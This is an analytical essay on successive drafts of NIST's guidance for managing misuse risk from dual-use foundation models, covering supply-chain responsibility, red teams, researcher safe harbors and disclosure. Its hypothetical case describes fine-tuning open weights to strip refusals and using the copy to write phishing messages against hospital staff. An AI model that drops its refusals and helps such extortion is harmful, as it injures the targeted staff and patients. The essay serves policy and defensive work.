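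The institute suggested similar work with three other kinds of organisation. Biological resource centres, which store and distribute samples of pathogens, could check researchers' credentials more carefully. Cloud laboratories, where customers run automated experiments remotely, could look for suspicious patterns. Contract research companies could learn to recognise worrying requests for specialised services. These defences also help against attackers who use open-weight models, because someone with an unrestricted model still needs materials and equipment.

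### A modified model sold inside an app

A hypothetical case shows how the two drafts differ in practice. A company publishes the weights of a large model that is skilled at hacking and persuasive writing but refuses to help with crime. Someone rents a few processors from a cloud company, fine-tunes a copy until it stops refusing, and uploads it to a hosting platform under a new name, promising that it will answer any request. A small firm builds the copy into an app for writing marketing emails and sells it through an app store. An extortion gang buys the app and uses it to write messages that trick hospital staff into revealing their passwords.

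| Stage | Who should act, first draft | Who should act, second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Before the weights are public | The developer, by testing what people could do with them | The developer, which also considers offering the model through an API first |
| Removing the refusals | Nobody | The person who removes them, by managing the risks of the change |
| Uploading the copy | The developer, by asking the platform to monitor for misuse | The platform, through its terms of service and monitoring, and the developer, by working with the platform |
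| Building the app | The developer, by publishing advice for such firms | The firm as well, by following the relevant objectives |
| Selling the app | Nobody, unless the developer learns of the app and asks the store to monitor it | The app store, through its terms of service and monitoring |
| Attacking the hospital | Nobody | Staff and other members of the public, by reporting the attack |
| After the attack | The developer, by reporting it and learning from it for future models | The developer, which also tells other developers |

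The second draft is a clear improvement if the firm is honest. An honest firm may have chosen the modified copy only because the original refused too many harmless requests. If it follows Objective 5, it will test whether customers can use the app for fraud, and it can add a filter or verify customers' identities. Because the app runs on the firm's own service, the firm can also notice when one customer writes hundreds of messages asking for passwords, and close the account.

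The advice has no effect on the person who removed the refusals, because they did it on purpose. Nobody asks the cloud company to look for such customers, and it couldn't realistically be expected to notice them. This job looks much like any other fine-tuning, and the company can't inspect every customer's data without invading their privacy. It could keep a record of who rented the processors, which might help the police later.

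The hosting platform has a harder decision because a model without refusals can have legitimate uses. The institute recommended testing models without safeguards and giving approved researchers access to them. Appendix B advises developers to work with platforms on copies "intended to increase misuse", but an uploader could add a sentence about safety research to the description without changing the model. A platform could instead assess how dangerous the modified model is and, if it is dangerous, limit downloads to researchers whose identity it has checked.

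Suppose the platform removes the copy after three weeks, by which time 4,000 people have downloaded it. The app keeps working because the firm has its own copy. Someone needs to warn the firm and the app store, but the institute didn't assign this to anyone. It suggested that platforms report evidence of misuse, without saying to whom. In Practice 7.3, it suggested that developers share confirmed reports with incident databases and other developers, but didn't mention app stores. The original developer may not know that the app contains its model, because the copy has a new name.

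The hospital's email service may have the last chance to stop the messages, but it doesn't clearly belong to any of the eight groups. The closest group is the platforms that host model output, which can share information. The institute did suggest in Appendix B that developers work with others to improve filtering and protect against fraud. A developer could apply Princeton's argument by giving email companies examples of what its model writes when it no longer refuses harmful requests.

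### What Section 3 leaves out

At the start of Section 3, the institute wrote that all these groups "should implement appropriate processes and risk mitigations", but for particular actions it mostly used "can" instead of "should". This matters less than it would in a law, because the whole document is voluntary. The larger problem is that developers have 20 practices, each with recommendations and suggested records, while the other groups have none of their own. A hosting platform could truthfully claim to follow Section 3 after adding one vague sentence to its terms of service, and an outsider would have no suggested records to check.

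The institute probably wrote so little because its task was to guide developers. When NIST announced the second draft, it said developers were still the main audience. That focus is also a reason to write the separate guidance that the Stanford researchers wanted.

The institute also left the dispute over responsibility unsettled. In the first draft, the statement of scope said that developers may "in some cases" share influence with a partner. The revised statement says that they may "in many cases" share responsibility with downstream actors, but the institute didn't explain how to divide it. The institute adopted a brief version of the AI Alliance's first solution and very little of its second, so other companies gained some advice while developers kept nearly all of their tasks.

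A single practice for hosting platforms would fix much of this. It could recommend that a platform publish its rules for modified models, name a contact for developers, record what it removes and why, and notify the original developer and any app makers it knows are using a removed copy. The platform's records would show whether it had done this. Small platforms would need a lighter version, but most of these steps take little work compared with testing a model.

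### The comments of March 2025

In the second comment round, the Center for AI Policy welcomed the expanded guidance for other actors as an important refinement. Its summary of its letter lists five changes it still wanted, including the request to set unacceptable levels of risk before measuring it. Three of the others would help companies further along the supply chain:

- The center asked NIST to clarify which records developers should share beyond their public reports. Practice 7.2 suggests sharing at least as much detail as the lists of documentation contain, but only "as appropriate". An app maker needs to know how easily people can get around a model's safeguards, and probably doesn't need to know how the developer protects its offices.
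- It asked that companies report security incidents as well as confirmed misuse. If someone steals a model's weights, nobody has yet misused the model, but hosting platforms would benefit from an immediate warning because the thief may try to upload it.
- It wanted an appendix with examples of deployment at different levels of access and openness. This would help a developer see which other companies it will depend on once it gives up control.

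The remaining request was for companies to promise not to punish employees who raise safety concerns in good faith.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) doesn't discuss Section 3 directly, but several of its proposals concern the same problem. The think tank objected to how NIST, following the OECD, divided an AI model's life into stages. It argued that because those stages overlap and need not follow a fixed order, they might be hard to use for deciding when to take a particular precaution. It preferred seven stages: collecting data, designing the model, training and evaluating it, deploying it, building applications, interacting with users, and continuing to monitor and maintain the model.

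This list is useful for dividing responsibility mainly because it separates deployment, applications and interaction with users, which different companies often control. In the invented case, the developer deployed the original model, the small firm built the application, and the gang was the user. The list doesn't settle who is responsible when two companies share a stage, but it makes it easier to see where a company has no instructions.

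The Institute for Security and Technology also warned that AI agents will make legal liability less clear. As agents act on the results of earlier actions and respond to each other, the link between the original deployer's intent and the outcome weakens. If one company's agent passed a harmful task to another's, each company could blame the other. NIST can't settle liability in voluntary guidance, but it could recommend that companies record which agent did what, so that a court or investigator could reconstruct the events.

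The think tank drafted a new Practice 6.6, which would have developers study the misuse they caught, the misuse they missed and why their protections failed. They would then improve their methods and share the lessons with others in the supply chain. The second draft already recommended testing detection systems periodically, so the new practice mainly adds studying failures and sharing lessons. A developer can rarely discover on its own what it missed, so the practice would depend on reports from app makers, platforms and victims.

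All of this advice depends on companies choosing to follow it. The Institute for Security and Technology argued that they have commercial reasons to do so, including fewer lawsuits, a better reputation and a better chance of winning government contracts. It cited a report by the consulting firm Bain, which found that companies with an effective approach to responsible AI made twice as much profit from their AI work as companies without one. That comparison doesn't show that responsibility caused the profit, because well-run companies may be better at both. The argument is strongest for large cloud companies that want government customers, and much weaker for a small hosting platform that attracts many of its visitors by offering models that never refuse.

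## Independent testing and public disclosure

The guidance is voluntary, so outsiders can learn whether a developer follows it only by testing the model themselves or relying on what the developer tells them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft covers both. It recommends that independent experts attack the model's safeguards (Practice 4.2) and that the developer promise not to take legal action against researchers who test the model in good faith (Practice 6.4). Under Objective 7, which covers disclosure, it recommends that the developer publish regular reports (7.1), give more detailed information to people who can hold it to account (7.2), and report misuse to AI incident databases (7.3).

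In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute kept all five practices but changed who checks the developer and whom the developer informs.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Who had asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teams (4.2) | Rely on independent external experts | Consider independence as one of several factors | No known request |
| Outside researchers (6.4) | Promise not to sue them or restrict their accounts | Same promise | No change |
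| Public reports (7.1) | Results of tests before release | Results of tests before and after release | Stanford HAI, in part |
| Detailed disclosure (7.2) | Inform independent recipients who can hold the developer to account | Inform others in the supply chain, to advance the science of AI safety | No known request |
| Incident reports (7.3) | Report incidents and hazards to databases | Report misuse to databases and other developers | No known request |
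| Documentation for every practice | Records to share with the public or selected people | Records to share or to keep for internal use | U.S. Chamber of Commerce |

### Who attacks the safeguards

The first draft told developers to rely on red teams of external experts who were "meaningfully independent" and had no incentives that conflicted with their task. Hiring outsiders doesn't guarantee independence, because a consultant who depends on a company for the next contract may be as reluctant to report bad news as an employee who wants the product released on time.

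Several commenters praised the rule. The Federation of American Scientists called the framework for red teams "particularly robust", citing its use of independent experts. Harvard's GETTING-Plurality Research Network welcomed external safety testing. CDT and Data & Society (2024) also endorsed the rule. Neither SIIA nor the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to it in its letter.

The institute nevertheless replaced it. Under the new text, developers would choose red teams for their ability to succeed at the task, based on factors such as expertise, independence, diversity of perspectives and a lack of conflicting incentives. CDT and Data & Society had asked for expertise and diversity because they worried that a team of narrow specialists would miss simple attacks. Experts in complex hacking might overlook phishing, for instance, and biologists might overlook disinformation about an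 outbreak. They wanted red teams to include public health professionals and advocates for victims of sexual imagery. The Federation of American Scientists also asked for people with lived experience of particular risks.

The institute may therefore have weakened the rule unintentionally when it combined the rule and these requests in one sentence. A developer can now follow the practice using only its own staff, as long as it has considered independence.

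One argument for this flexibility is that few people know enough about biological weapons to test a model properly, and a small developer may not find any who are both independent and available. A skilled employee may also find flaws that a less skilled outsider would miss. But independence matters most when a red team finds nothing. That result is evidence of safety only if the team tried hard, and outsiders have little reason to trust the developer's assurance that it did. A developer could use its own staff to find and fix problems, then have an independent team test the model again before release. In its second letter, CDT wrote that developers should not rely exclusively on internal experts, because independent ones add scrutiny and accountability.

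The institute also stopped suggesting that developers indemnify red teams, which means covering their liability if someone sues them over their work with the model. It now suggests that developers waive legal liability, but a waiver would normally cover only the developer's own claims. A tester whose work accidentally damaged another company's system might be unprotected.

One change to the suggested records does let red teams say more, because the summary of results now includes their own interpretation of the outcome. If a team fails to break a safeguard but thinks it would have succeeded with another week, readers should be able to learn that from the summary.

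Two organisations also wanted more frequent testing. IAPS recommended more uses for red teams before release. The Federation of American Scientists proposed safety tests throughout development, with benchmarks that a model must meet before moving to the next stage, followed by a gradual release. NIST added testing during and after training and expanded its advice on releasing models in stages, but it did not tell developers to set such benchmarks.

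### Protection for outside researchers

Red teams test models at the developer's invitation, but many researchers test them without being invited. Under Practice 6.4, the developer publishes a policy on how to report flaws and promises not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they follow the policy in good faith. This promise is called a safe harbor. The developer also considers giving vetted researchers access to versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

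The researchers who commented for Stanford HAI supported the practice. They pointed out that social media companies' terms of service had made research on those platforms less effective, and that people doing good-faith computer security work had faced legal threats. They wanted the institute to specify what a safe harbor should contain:

- a way for researchers to appeal when the developer accuses them of breaking its terms of service
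- a statement of what information is enough to show good faith
- reasons for any action the developer takes against a researcher
- clear expectations about telling the developer before publishing
- a list of the terms that don't apply to good-faith research

These details matter because a researcher's requests can look exactly like an attacker's. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model would help the extortion gang in the hospital example. She asks it to write messages that trick nurses into revealing their passwords, and an automated system suspends her account. The safe harbor formally protects her, but she can't continue until she reaches someone who can restore her access. If she publishes the flaw after 30 days and the company had expected 90, it can claim she didn't act in good faith.

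The institute added none of these terms in the second draft. It asked only for a "clear" safe harbor policy and added the policy to the suggested records. Offering a safe harbor also remains voluntary for each company. The Federation of American Scientists had published a proposal to put such protections into law, which would cover researchers even when a company did not want to be tested.

### Repeating a developer's tests

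Stanford HAI distinguished between letting outsiders repeat a developer's tests and letting them run their own. Repeating a test can reveal whether the developer's result is right, but researchers also need to be able to choose their own questions so that they can find dangers the developer never tested for.

In May 2024, only three of 14 major developers ran tests for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce, according to an index that the Stanford researchers cited. The first draft asked for a description of each test "in enough detail to reproduce it", but the researchers thought developers would interpret this wording in different ways. They wanted the institute to specify the details, including data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters (the settings used when running the model) and evaluator models (models that grade the answers).

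The institute copied this list almost word for word into the second draft's documentation for Practice 4.1. No other comment matches the new text on outside scrutiny as closely.

The institute adopted less of the researchers' other advice. The researchers argued that a description of a test is often not enough, because small differences in how people carry it out can change the result considerably. They wanted developers to release materials such as code and test data, or at least part of them if the rest was confidential. For example, a company could publish only the code that turns test questions into prompts. The institute still asks for a representative subset of the data and doesn't mention the code. The researchers also wanted developers to report publicly how much of the test data had appeared in the training data. The institute still asks developers to measure this overlap but doesn't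 specifically ask them to publish it.

Stanford HAI wanted the same openness when a developer hires an outside firm. Its example was Anthropic's work with Gryphon, a biosecurity company, on measuring dangerous biological abilities. Such a test is more independent than one the developer runs alone, but other scientists still need enough information to judge it.

### What the public learns

In its transparency reports, a developer describes its tests, safeguards, relevant training data and internal decision-making. The first draft allowed the developer to leave out test details that would endanger the public if published, and safeguard details that would make the safeguards ineffective.

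SIIA called this wording overly broad. It warned that reports on risks and how a company manages them could become a "roadmap for malicious behavior", and that companies might hesitate to release models if disclosure exposed them to legal liability. In their summary of the letter, Abbate and Lekas suggested reviewing the practices from an attacker's point of view. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported keeping documentation but asked NIST to clarify that companies did not have to make it public. Neither trade body objected in its letter to the cost of disclosure.

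The security concern is valid for some details. If a red team gets past a filter in 100 of 2,000 attempts (invented figures), publishing the 100 successful prompts would help attackers until the developer fixes the filter. Publishing the 5% success rate would help attackers very little and would be very informative for customers. Liability is a weaker reason for secrecy. Admitting a weakness may give a company's opponents evidence in court, but hiding it for that reason protects the company rather than the people the model might harm.

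The Chamber got most of what it wanted. The first draft already let companies show their records to selected people instead of the public, but it described the records as information to share. The second draft adds internal record-keeping as a purpose and suggests that a company might share sensitive details only with national security authorities. The Federation of American Scientists had praised the first draft's lists for creating a paper trail that outside auditors might use. Developers can still create that trail, but they can now more easily justify withholding it from auditors.

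The revised draft keeps the public report, which now also includes tests done after release and plans for improving safety and security. Developers disclose data sources only "when possible", and they describe how they make decisions about risk but no longer describe the organisation's internal structure.

The addition of tests after release partly meets Stanford HAI's request for more information about what happens once people start using a model. But Stanford HAI mainly wanted developers to publish aggregate data on use, as social media companies do for harmful content on their platforms. Schuett and colleagues similarly wanted reports to cover the fields in which people use a model, the tasks it performs and the trends in its use. Data on use is needed to learn whether people are asking a model for phishing messages, because a test after release can show only that the model is still able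 to write convincing ones. The institute did not add data on use to the contents of the reports.

Schuett and colleagues also asked the institute to align the guidance with the commitments companies made in Seoul and with a G7 code of conduct. The second draft suggests considering both when writing transparency reports. It leaves out two of their more specific ideas, which were that developers explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and that they publish a policy on what they will share, with whom, and what they will withhold. With such a policy, a reader could tell whether a company left something out of a report because of a rule it set in advance or because the result was embarrassing.

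### People with the power to object

The biggest change is in Practice 7.2. In the first draft, its purpose was "to promote accountability". Developers were to share information regularly with recipients who were independent of the development process and could hold the company to account, "such as by disclosing risk management deficiencies publicly".

The U.S. AI Safety Institute removed the recommendations on accountability and on independent recipients. The guidance now recommends that developers share information "as appropriate" with other developers, companies that deploy their models, and others in the supply chain. The stated purpose is "to advance the science of AI safety".

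Suppose a developer finds that its filter misses half of all requests for phishing messages, and releases the model anyway. Under the first draft, an independent auditor would have learned about this and could have told the public. Under the second, the developer might tell an app maker, which could add its own filter but, because it depends on the model, has little reason to criticise its supplier in public. An auditor could still receive the information, because the institute counts auditors as part of the supply chain, but the developer doesn't have to share it with one or let the auditor publish its findings.

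Under Practice 6.3, the institute added a suggested record, which it labelled "for internal use", where developers summarise possible deficiencies in their risk management and any errors they have found in their disclosures. The first draft intended independent recipients to be able to make such deficiencies public.

It isn't obvious what prompted the change. EPIC (2024) had asked for the opposite. It wanted strong incentives and accountability mechanisms so that companies would follow the guidance faithfully. The trade bodies' objections don't explain the change either. They feared that sensitive information would reach attackers, but a company could have avoided that by informing an auditor who published only that a problem existed. NIST said that comments had "meaningfully strengthened" the guidelines, but it did not list this change in its announcement or explain it.

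Accountability is still one of the aims of Objective 7, and according to the section on the supply chain, outside auditors help maintain it. Under that section, auditors should also review the documentation that developers are now allowed to withhold. The simplest fix would be for the institute to restore the sentence on independent recipients and keep the new advice on sharing information with other companies, since the two don't conflict.

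### Telling the government and reporting incidents

Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to report some information directly to the government before releasing a model, including its estimated risk and what the government could do to reduce that risk. If a new model would make criminals much better at hacking, for example, officials could put more resources into cybersecurity beforehand. Confidential reports would also avoid much of the danger that SIIA saw in public ones.

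The commenters treated the notification rule in Executive Order 14110 as the minimum, and that rule also covered red-team results. It ended when the order was revoked in January 2025. The draft doesn't replace it, because it mentions national security authorities only as possible recipients of sensitive documentation.

Commenters also disagreed with the institute about incident reporting. The Center for Data Innovation asked for a mechanism to report misuse after release. The first draft already recommended reporting verified misuse to incident databases, but it set no deadline and let each developer decide which events to report. The center may have wanted a common system, which the draft did not provide. Stanford HAI asked the institute to endorse adverse event reporting, which would help regulators follow emerging risks. IAPS wanted separate objectives for collecting information about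 misuse and responding to it, but the institute kept both in Objective 6.

Schuett and colleagues asked for reports to include near misses and to distinguish safety incidents from security incidents, because the two usually need different responses. In a near miss, such as a fault that switches off a model's filters for two hours without anyone exploiting it, there is no misuse to report, but other developers could learn how to avoid the same fault. The first draft's title for Practice 7.3 mentioned "hazards" as well as incidents, which could have covered near misses. In the second draft, the institute removed that word and added other developers to the suggested recipients, so a company can warn its competitors about an attack that might also work on their models.

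NIST has since proposed, in workshop slides, developing recommendations on how to respond to AI misuse and malfunctions that harm national security or public safety. Another set of slides on NIST's website defines incident reporting as formally notifying a designated government body within a set period. This definition is much closer to what Stanford HAI wanted than Practice 7.3, which lets developers decide what to report and when.
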